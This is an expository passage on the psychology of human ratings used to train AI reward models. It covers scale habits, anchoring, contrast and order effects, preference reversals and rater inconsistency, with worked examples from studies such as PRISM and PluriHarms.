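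Hindsight is less reliable when chance affects the outcome. A diner may get a bad meal at a well-chosen restaurant because the chef is ill, and a rater who scored the recommendation afterwards would penalise sound advice. Simulation may help, because a developer can run the same decision many times and show the rater the whole range of results. Fifty simulated runs of the disk-clearing shortcut would include about one disaster, and a rater who saw all 50 could weigh the 490 minutes saved against the 1,000 minutes lost.

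## How an impression becomes a number: scale use, anchoring and contrast

A rater who has formed an opinion of an answer still has to turn it into a number. Two people may both think a chatbot's reply is fairly good, yet one gives it a 5 out of 7 and the other a 6. Developers who train models on ratings usually treat the number as the rater's opinion plus some noise. Psychologists study the step from impression to number separately, because a person's habits with scales, the numbers they have just seen and the other items in the batch can all change the number without changing the impression.

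Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, tried to separate forming an impression from turning it into a number. They showed 50 online workers five circles, one at a time, and asked them to place each in one of ten bands, from the smallest tenth of the set to the largest. The smallest circle came first, then the three largest in increasing order, then the second-smallest. Afterwards, 25 workers correctly recalled that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had placed the first in a higher band. Some of the 16 may have guessed, since guessing alone would make about half of the 50 workers right. The others apparently knew the last circle was larger but still scored it lower, probably because it came straight after three big ones.

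### Habits with scales

The points on a scale from 1 to 7 are in order, but the steps between them may not be equal. A rater may raise a score from 4 to 5 for a small improvement but give a 7 only to something close to perfect.

People also use different parts of the scale. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people rated 1,000 texts on a slider from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One gave 391 texts a 0 and 234 a 100, while the other two did not favour the ends this way. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same 148 submissions from an experiment on creative teamwork, and their individual averages ranged from 3.05 to 5.36.

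Crowding at the ends of a scale can have causes other than personal habit. When annotators for *IntelliAsk* (2026) rated research questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding, more than 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5. Perhaps they saw these qualities as nearly yes-or-no, in which case the extreme scores were accurate. Generosity seems more likely in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), where users gave 44% of their conversations with a chatbot the top score. An expert who read 50 of those conversations gave 27 of them a lower score.

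The same person may also use the scale differently when the form changes. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that consumers who gave a score before writing a review rated good service higher and bad service lower than those who wrote first. The researchers think writing makes people weigh the details, while an immediate score reflects their first emotional reaction. If the same is true of AI outputs, asking raters for their reasons before their score would bring the scores closer to the middle.

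### What an average assumes

Suppose two raters score four answers, A to D, and agree completely on their order.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who saves high scores for the best | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Rater who saves low scores for the worst | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

One chatbot wrote B and C, and another wrote A and D. The top rater's scores average 2.5 for the first chatbot and 4 for the second, while the bottom rater's average 5.5 and 4. The two raters would agree on every pairwise comparison of these answers, yet they give different chatbots the higher average. Pooling their scores hides this disagreement, because both chatbots then average exactly 4.

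Averages can also mislead when different raters score different answers. Suppose a strict rater would give two answers a 2 and a 3, and a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 6. If the lenient rater scores only the worse answer and the strict rater only the better one, the worse answer gets the higher score, 5 to 3.

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) show that raters must treat the steps of a scale as equal for their average ratings to reveal which of two text-generating systems people prefer. Whether raters do this is impossible to verify. They cite a survey of 38 papers that used such scales, in which 31 assumed equal steps and only one gave a justification.

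Even when the steps between scores are equal, whole-number scores can rank two systems wrongly because rounding discards information. Suppose a rater privately values answers on a continuous scale and always rounds up. One chatbot writes only answers worth 2.9, which become 3. Another writes answers worth 2.1 and 3.1 equally often, which become 3 and 4. The first chatbot is better on average, 2.9 to 2.6, but the second has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that rounding can reverse a preference only if the true averages are within a point of each other, as they often are when a new system is a small improvement on an old one.

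Comparing systems by their average scores also assumes that people choose between systems by their average output. A company might prefer one of two chatbots, then refuse to use either after learning that both occasionally insult customers. Adding the same insults to both doesn't change which chatbot has the higher average, but the company no longer prefers either.

Finally, averaging several people's scores requires a shared scale. Two people shown the same 0-to-100 scale don't share one if one person's scores run from 0 to 10 and the other's from 90 to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a proof that averaging is legitimate if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives them the same two numbers. They therefore recommend a continuous scale with examples of a perfect output and a terrible one. Providing such examples is feasible for translation, where good outputs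 resemble each other, but not for stories or conversation, which can be excellent in many different ways. A continuous scale doesn't solve the problem by itself either, as shown by the Estonian annotator who put 625 scores at the two ends of a slider.

These problems can affect conclusions about real systems. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked people to rate stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes. They made five predictions: three that people would prefer each model to the next smaller one, and two about human-written stories. Averages of 1-to-5 ratings confirmed only two of the five, though the tests had ample statistical power. All five held when each person instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system's output to another's.

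### Correcting for the rater

The simplest correction is *centring*, which subtracts each rater's average from all their scores. The strict rater's 2 and 3 become −0.5 and 0.5, and so do the lenient rater's 5 and 6. Centring assumes that raters differ only by a constant and that they saw equally good answers on average. A rater who happened to receive a batch of bad answers would look harsh, and centring would raise scores that deserved to be low.

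Centring is unnecessary if every rater scores every item. The strictest rater in *Too Late to Prune* lowered every team's average by the same amount, so the comparison between teams was the same with or without a correction.

Many researchers also divide by the spread of each rater's scores, which produces *z-scores*. This makes scores from a rater who uses the whole scale comparable with scores from one who stays in the middle, but it still assumes that the steps between scores are equal. *ReasonEdit* (2026) avoids that assumption by converting each annotator's 1-to-5 scores to percentiles. A 5 from someone who gives that score to only a tenth of the items becomes the 95th percentile, the midpoint of the top tenth, while a 5 from someone who gives it to half the items becomes the 75th. Percentiles still depend on annotators getting equally good batches, because they make any two batches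 look equally good even when they aren't.

These corrections are unreliable for a rater who has scored only a few items. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, addresses this by combining each rater's data with everyone else's. The method starts from a reward model's score $\hat r$ for an answer and predicts the rating that person $j$ will give it on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j \hat r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

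The slope $\alpha_j$ describes how much the person stretches the scale, and $\beta_j$ is their baseline. The method estimates both from the person's own ratings, then moves the estimates toward the average for all raters. If true slopes vary between people with variance $\tau^2$, and one person's estimated slope has sampling variance $V$, that estimate gets a weight of $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$. When $V$ is three times $\tau^2$, the final slope is one quarter the person's own estimate and three quarters the average.

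Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots. Using a separate line for each person instead of one line for everybody reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the gain came from the baselines, and would have appeared even if the reward model's scores had been random. Age, region, education and politics did not predict how people used the scale, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation in baselines. A developer therefore can't replace the personal correction with one for each demographic group.

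### Treating each step as a hurdle

*Item-response models*, which psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires, treat ratings as ordered categories instead of measurements. In the many-facet Rasch model, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, present it, the probability $p_k$ of choosing category $k$ depends on four things:

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

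Here $\theta_n$ is how much of the quality item $n$ has, $\delta_i$ is how demanding question $i$ is, $\alpha_j$ is how severe rater $j$ is, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving from category $k-1$ to category $k$. Each threshold has its own value, so the steps on the scale can be unequal.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and $\delta$ and the threshold between 4 and 5 are both 0. If raters are choosing between those two scores, one with a severity of 0 picks the 5 in 73% of cases, and one with a severity of 1 picks it in 50%. The rater is in effect comparing the answer with a hurdle instead of a second answer, so these are the probabilities the Boltzmann model gives for two answers that differ in quality by 1 and by 0.

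Estimating severity requires some overlap between raters. If two people score entirely different answers, and no chain of other raters connects them, the model can't separate a rater's harshness from the quality of the answers. The basic model also assumes that all raters share the same thresholds. *VetScore* (2026) relaxes this assumption by estimating separate thresholds for each person who judged the potential harm of claims in veterinary advice. The thresholds differed substantially, and the researchers concluded that the annotators had used the scale differently rather than inconsistently.

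Raters can therefore see much the same thing and still have low agreement. In *Too Late to Prune*, a standard measure of agreement was close to zero because some raters were so much stricter than others, although their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Raters can also agree well when a scale's levels are out of order. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so the scale's levels did not mark successive degrees of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question, with a coefficient of 0.76. People had also struggled to make fine distinctions on the genocide question, and the original dataset's creators had reduced its five responses to two.

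A further assumption is that a rater's severity stays constant. A single severity value cannot describe a rater whose standards change, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters' behaviour may change during a task and that a rating may depend on the items before it.

*Anchoring vignettes*, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, measure each person's scale directly. In their surveys, people rated their own situation and those of a few imaginary people in short descriptions. Raters of AI outputs could all score the same few reference answers alongside the new ones. Suppose one rater gives a reference answer a 3 and a new answer a 4, while another gives the reference a 6 and the new answer a 5. The second rater gave the new answer a higher score than the first rater did, but only the first rater thinks it is better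 than the reference.

Vignettes work even when raters' batches differ in quality, but only if each rater uses the scale the same way for the reference answers as for the other answers, and all raters perceive the reference answers alike. The second condition is doubtful for AI outputs, because raters may disagree about whether a reference answer is any good.

### Anchoring

Reference answers can also anchor the scores they are meant to calibrate. *Anchoring* is the pull of a judgment toward a number or example seen beforehand. In the classic experiment, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People watched it stop, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

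Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust too little. The experiment is persuasive because a wheel of fortune obviously contains no information about the United Nations, so people had no good reason to move their estimates toward its number.

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) looked for anchoring in ratings of chatbots. They randomly assigned 77 online workers to four groups, and each group judged 50 sets of replies by three chatbots. Workers scored the replies for readability and for coherence with the conversation, using any numbers they liked. Two groups also saw a standard reply with a score of 100 for both qualities. One group that saw the standard reply and one that didn't rated both qualities on a single screen, while the other two groups rated them on separate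 screens.

| | Average without standard | Average with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Questions on separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 |

The standard brought scores closer to 100 in both layouts, and the effect was larger for readability than for coherence. Haste doesn't seem to explain the effect, since workers who finished faster than average gave similar scores with and without the standard, while slower workers gave much higher scores when they had seen it. However, the groups were small, and the workers chose their own pace.

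Showing the standard also usually increased agreement. On separate screens, the agreement coefficient for coherence rose from 0.15 to 0.73, though it fell slightly for readability, from 0.87 to 0.84. Earlier researchers had recommended such standards because they make ratings more consistent. Santhanam and colleagues suggest that part of this consistency may arise because the standard draws raters toward the same number, which would increase agreement without improving accuracy.

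The experiment can't show that this pull was a mistake. Workers who are free to use any numbers need to know what the numbers mean, and they can learn that from seeing a decent reply scored 100. People in the other groups had to invent their own unit. A fairer counterpart to the wheel of fortune would show some workers the same standard reply with a score of 50. Those workers should then halve all their scores, and only a departure from half would count as bias. Santhanam and colleagues also note that they always showed the number and the reply together, so either could have caused the effect.

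Later work on language models has used similar standards without testing their influence. After half an hour of training, annotators for *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) scored responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer that represented a 5. Two annotators gave the same response identical scores 52% of the time and differed by more than one point 17% of the time. Annotators can therefore disagree often even when they share an example of the top score. Nobody scored the same responses without the example, so its effect is unknown.

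*Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined a related anchor, a label that an AI system suggests and a person corrects. People did not form a lasting impression of the system's accuracy from its first suggestions. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of the system's errors uncorrected. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.

### The rest of the batch

A mediocre answer looks better after several terrible ones. Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*, in which a rating shifts away from the surrounding items. They call a shift toward those items *assimilation*.

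Harry Helson proposed in the 1940s that people judge each stimulus against an *adaptation level*, a kind of running average of what they have experienced. In the formulation given by *theories of contextual judgement*, the judgment rises with the stimulus and falls as the average of the earlier stimuli rises. An answer whose true quality is 6 seems good in a batch of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, where the average is 5, but poor in a batch of 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the average is 7.

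The average can't be the whole explanation. The batch 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 also averages 5, but there the answer worth 6 is close to the best, whereas in the batch that reaches 10 it is far below the best. Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory* (1965) takes this into account. It holds that people compromise between two ways of using a scale. They divide the distance between the worst and best items into equal parts, and they also try to use each category equally often. If $x$ is an item's quality and its rank counts upward from the worst of $N$ items, the judgment is

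$$J = w\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}$$

The weight $w$ determines how much the range matters compared with the rank. $J$ runs from 0 to 1, so on a scale from 1 to 7 the score is $1 + 6J$. With equal weights, the answer worth 6 comes out as follows:

| Batch | Range part | Rank part | Score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 + 6 × 0.625 = 4.75 |
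| 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 + 6 × 0.375 = 3.25 |

The worst answer is equally good in both batches, and so is the best, so the entire difference in scores comes from rank. An answer worth 6 scores 4.75 in the weaker batch, but an answer must be worth 8 to get that score in the stronger one. In the batch from 3 to 7, the answer worth 6 would score 5.5, although a rule based on the batch's average alone predicts the same score as in the batch from 2 to 10.

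A developer who collects ratings after each round of training could miss real progress. If a new version improves every answer by the same amount, each answer keeps its rank and its position between the worst and best answers, so the scores stay the same. Only raters who remember the old version, or who see old and new answers mixed together, would report the improvement.

Wang and Pananjady observed such a shift in another experiment with circles. Two groups of 25 workers scored a series of ten circles that ended with the same five large ones. The first group started with five small circles, and the second started with the same five large ones. On the ten bands, the final five circles averaged 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second. Some difference was correct, because the instructions asked for each circle's place in the whole series. But the second group had given the same large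 circles an average of 7.94 the first time, so their score fell by more than a point as the workers learned what to expect.

### When the previous item pulls and when it pushes

Raters can easily notice contrast in their own ratings. One of the Estonian annotators said that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. Wang and Pananjady cite similar patterns in court decisions and loan reviews, where a decision tends to differ from the one before. People may expect a good case to follow a bad one, as gamblers expect red after a run of black.

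The opposite pattern appears in film ratings. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, analysed a million ratings from the website MovieLens. People gave the next film an average of 2.72 stars after rating one of the worst films and 4.16 after rating one of the best. Most of that gap arises because people tend to rate good films together and bad films together. Compared with each film's usual rating, the next score was only 0.05 stars lower after a bad film and 0.03 higher after a good one.

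Successive ratings still resembled each other after the researchers adjusted for each film's and each user's average rating. The correlation was positive for more than 70% of users, compared with fewer than half when they shuffled the order of the ratings, and it weakened slowly as the ratings grew further apart. But users chose what to rate and when, and someone who rates several favourite westerns in a row will give a run of unusually high scores even if no score influences the next.

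In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found clear evidence in three datasets of paid annotations that an item's score depends on the previous item. A bad item lowered the next score in some cases and raised it in others.

According to Wang and Pananjady's review, research on sports and talent contests suggests that judges who focus on what a performance has in common with the previous one score it closer to that one, while judges who focus on the differences score it further away. If this carries over to AI outputs, a rater who knows that two replies come from the same chatbot might score the second closer to the first. A rater who sees them as rival entries would look for differences, which could push the scores apart. No study cited here has tested this with chatbots.

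Other questions about the same item can also serve as context. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Splitting the two questions across two screens significantly changed the labels, and so did changing their order.

### Undoing the effect of order

If each rater sees the items in a different random order, order effects don't consistently favour any one item, but they still add noise to every score. In a competition with a single running order, who benefits depends on chance. Wang and Pananjady therefore tried to calculate what the scores would have been without order effects.

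Their model describes a sensible judge who has no idea what is coming. If the $t$-th item ranks $r$-th from the bottom among the items so far, the judge gives it a score of

$$\frac{r}{t+1}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. The first item always gets 1/2, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. Wang and Pananjady proved that if every order is equally likely, no other way of scoring gives a smaller average squared error in estimating the items' final places. A careful judge working in good faith can therefore produce biased scores simply through not knowing the future.

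For the five circles described at the start, the model predicts these scores:

| Position in the series | True rank | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Sorting the circles by score puts the last one below the first, which is the mistake most of the workers made. The correction algorithm treats each score as a rank among the items so far. A score of 0.33 on the fifth item is closest to 2/6, so the algorithm inserts that circle second from the bottom and shifts the larger ones up. Repeating this for each item in turn recovers the true order exactly if the scores follow the model without noise. Wang and Pananjady proved that, with noise, the average error of the resulting ranking is proportional to the size of the noise, and that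 no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Real raters bring prior experience to the first item. Workers scored even the first circle higher when it was large, perhaps because they had seen examples in the instructions or knew how big their screens were. An algorithm that treats the first score as meaningless therefore corrects too much. Wang and Pananjady represent prior experience as $n_0$ imaginary earlier items, which changes the formula to $r/(n_0+t+1)$. The larger $n_0$ is, the less the algorithm changes the raw order.

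Whether the correction helped depended on the data. When the workers had seen five circles in every possible order, the raw scores already gave a good ranking and the correction made it worse, especially with a small $n_0$. In the series of ten circles, the correction improved on the raw scores when $n_0$ was 5 or 10, but did badly when $n_0$ was 0. It also improved the ranking in the difficult series of five. Wang and Pananjady recommend keeping the raw scores and using the corrected ranking as a prompt to look again.

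The method is also limited for training a reward model. It is close to range-frequency theory with all the weight on rank, so it recovers the order of the answers but not how far apart they are.

### Does comparing two answers avoid all this?

Pairwise comparison removes most of the problem of scale use. A rater who prefers A to B will choose A whether they would have scored the two answers 3 and 2 or 7 and 6. Raj proved that correcting for a rater's use of the scale, by shifting scores or stretching them by a positive factor, never changes which of two answers has the higher predicted score. On PRISM, the predictions matched people's choices 68.3% of the time both before and after the correction.

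This protection disappears if a developer builds a pair from two people's scores, such as a strict rater's 4 and a lenient rater's 5. Differences in scale use also return when raters have to say how much better an answer is, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

Comparing two answers doesn't set a zero point for the scale, so it can't show whether either answer is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the compared pairs. But these labels form a three-point scale, and raters can be strict or lenient on it, as they can on a seven-point one.

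Anchoring, like a rater's generous mood, doesn't change the result of a comparison if it affects both answers equally. A number attached to only one answer, such as a star rating from earlier users, would bias the comparison.

Contrast also cancels when the answers differ in only one quality, because in range-frequency theory the better item in a batch always scores higher, whatever else the batch contains. When the answers differ in several qualities, the context may change which one the rater prefers. Suppose a rater scores accuracy and warmth by where each falls in its recent range, then adds the two scores. One answer has an accuracy of 8 and a warmth of 4, and the other has 6 and 5. If both qualities have recently ranged from 0 to 10, the more accurate answer wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If warmth has instead ranged only from 3 to 5, the one-point difference in warmth covers half the range, and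 the warmer answer wins by 1.6 to 1.3.

A comparison protects against contrast only if the rater can see both items at once. When Wang and Pananjady asked workers at the end of a series whether the first or last circle was larger, the workers had to answer from memory. In one series, the last circle was larger than the first, and 25 of 50 workers got it right. In another, those two circles were swapped, and 47 of 50 got it right. Three large circles in between had apparently made the last one seem small in both series, which misled many workers in the first and helped those in the second. Raters who compare two long answers may have the same difficulty if the first has scrolled off the screen by the time they finish the second.

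## Whether a stable preference lies behind the score

Every formula so far assumes that the rater's preferences exist before anyone asks about them. The Boltzmann model adds noise to the rater's values, the regret model compares them with the best available decision, and corrections for scale use are meant to recover them from distorted numbers. The formulas also assume that equivalent questions reveal the same preference, so a rater who scores answer A above answer B should also pick A when the two appear together.

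Since the 1960s, psychologists have been documenting cases where people's order of preference depends on the form of the question, and others where people answer without having a preference.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, a safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

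When students had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Psychologists call such a switch a *preference reversal*. Differences in how people use a scale can't explain these reversals, because someone who overstates every price should still ask more for the bet they prefer.

Random slips don't explain the reversals well either. Suppose each answer reflects one true preference, plus an independent slip that happens less than half the time. The students priced the long shot higher in 88% of pairs, so most of them would truly have preferred it. But they chose it only 49% of the time, so their choices would have been almost random. That is hard to believe, because they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, where 1 meant "slight" and 4 "very strong", and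 the ratings were just as high in the pairs they reversed.

Money and careful thought reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash, after an experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, compared with 11% for the opposite switch.

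Lichtenstein and Slovic think people anchor their price for a bet on the amount they could win. Choosing between two bets offers no such anchor. Results from 49 other pairs of bets fit this explanation. The size of the possible win affected prices but not choices, and the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices.

Something stable may still lie behind the score. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that changing the form of the answer changed the order in which people preferred gambles, whereas changing the surrounding gambles mostly changed the numbers people gave. Under some conditions, adding the subjective values of the odds and the money explained people's ratings, and multiplying the same two values explained their prices. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the safe bet's $4 prize has a value of 0.125 to someone and the long shot's $16 prize has a value of 0.5.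 Ignoring the losses, adding gives ratings of 1.12 for the safe bet and 0.83 for the long shot, while multiplying gives prices of 0.12 and 0.17. This person rates the safe bet higher but prices the long shot higher, so they have no single order of preference between the bets, even though they value money and odds the same way throughout.

### Judging alone and side by side

The order can change even when people answer on the same scale. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and others saw only one. An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

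| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Each student saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Each student saw both | $19 | $27 |

Hsee explains the reversal by arguing that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw one dictionary therefore relied on the cover, while those who saw both could also use the number of entries. The price gap among students who saw only one dictionary was not statistically significant by itself, but the reversal was.

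Hsee then used the idea to predict a reversal between two job candidates. One had better university grades, and the other had written more programs in an unfamiliar computer language, 70 compared with 10. Students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than the number of programs. As predicted, they offered a higher salary to the candidate with better grades when they saw only one candidate, and to the more experienced candidate when they saw both.

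People who judge items alone can even value a larger set less than a smaller one. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set containing the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many studies with reversals between separate and joint evaluation, and explain them the same way.

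If raters of AI outputs behave like these students, a thorough answer with a typo should do worse in ratings than in comparisons. A rater who sees it alone notices the typo but may not realize how much other answers leave out.

Unlike the reversals with bets, this kind is compatible with a stable preference. A student may always want more entries but learn that 10,000 is few only from seeing the second dictionary. The two questions aren't really equivalent, because seeing both dictionaries gives the student more information. That is a reason to trust comparisons, but they can also make a difference seem important when no user would notice it. Most people who ask a chatbot something read only one answer, like the students who saw only one dictionary.

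### Preferences made on the spot, and answers without any

Reversals led the psychologist Paul Slovic to argue in 1995 that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling one from memory. This is called a *constructed preference*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They give the familiar example that people choose differently when told a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate.

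Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

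Constructed preferences and non-attitudes should produce different patterns of scores. Suppose a rater scores a chatbot's refusal to joke about a politician. If the rater constructs a preference, the score may be high when the instructions mention fairness and low when they mention humour, but it should be fairly repeatable under the same instructions. A rater with a non-attitude may give a different score each time, even when the question and instructions are the same.

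### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for reversals in judgments of AI outputs by checking whether the answer with the higher rating also won a direct comparison. They used 500 pairs of answers by the language model Alpaca. Thirteen online workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them in pairs and could call them equal.

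The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs, but most of these differences involve a tie:

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27% |
| Both formats produced a tie | 13% |
| One format produced a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14% |

Only the last row contains outright reversals. Where both formats produced a winner, they named the same one 66% of the time.

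Raters also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half a match, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the two formats agree about 63% of the time. The headline figure of 59% therefore seems to reflect mostly ordinary disagreement between people.

The format may still have added to the disagreement. Each side of the comparison between formats combined several workers' judgments, which should have reduced the noise and raised agreement above what a single worker achieves. To measure the effect of format properly, the researchers would have needed a second group of workers using each format. Without one, it is also hard to interpret their finding that scoring two answers side by side from 1 to 7 gave a different result from scoring them separately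 in 58% of pairs. And because different people did the rating and the comparing, the data can't show whether anyone contradicted themselves the way Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did.

Some workers' written explanations suggest that the format changed what they looked at. One task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used two names only once each. Neither of the two answers followed the instructions. Workers who saw the longer answer alone listed the rules it broke, and it received a 2, while the shorter one received a 4. When workers compared the answers, two of three preferred the longer one, and one of those two called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison".

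Training experiments give stronger evidence of a systematic difference between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both provided by GPT-3.5. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people made comparisons, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39%. When people gave ratings, the rating-trained model did slightly better. With a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge, each training format clearly won when the evaluation used the same format. Random errors would not favour the matching format. However, the training labels came from an AI rather than people, and in the clearest case the verdicts did too.

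### Raters who contradict themselves

To find out whether a person has a stable preference, a researcher has to ask that person more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. The first three test whether the rater gives the same answer at a later time, when the wording changes, and when the items appear in a different order. The fourth tests whether the rater's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

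They searched for repeated questions in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations that Raj used to study scale use. In 44 cases, a person had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers sorted these cases into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What lies behind the score | One person's scores for the same answer | Cases |
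|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment based on what stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though not yet a settled one | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

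They recommend leaving non-attitudes out of training or giving them less weight, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing tasks that cause artifacts.

The scores alone can't separate these kinds. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about its content, and they acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look identical. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Even the scores for "Hello" could instead reflect contrast with earlier replies, because people rated PRISM answers during whole conversations.

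Their broader count of inconsistency in PRISM is less convincing. It consists of 136 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to items with nearly identical prompts. But in about half of these cases the chatbot's answers were different, which gave the rater good reason to change the score.

The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. A person's scores for the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Gaps of more than 30 points were rare for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) and most common for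 the reactor pair (24%).

### Filtering out the inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful in 18.6% of cases and shifts the average harm rating by 13 points.

This analysis measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to random groups of requests scored by the same person. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half's. If both halves contributed the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

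The changed verdicts come from simulations that drew five raters at a time. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% is apparently the sum of the two, in which case removing the less consistent raters changes the verdict on about 11% of requests.

A more serious problem is that people who draw careful distinctions can be rated as inconsistent on this measure. Suppose two people rate five requests about drugs, ranging from a safety question to a recipe. One gives harm scores of 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95, and the other gives 5, 30, 50, 70 and 95. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the second person counts as much less consistent, although both might repeat their scores exactly a week later. The second person's average is also lower, so removing such people would make the data look stricter by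 discarding the view that many requests on a sensitive subject are harmless.

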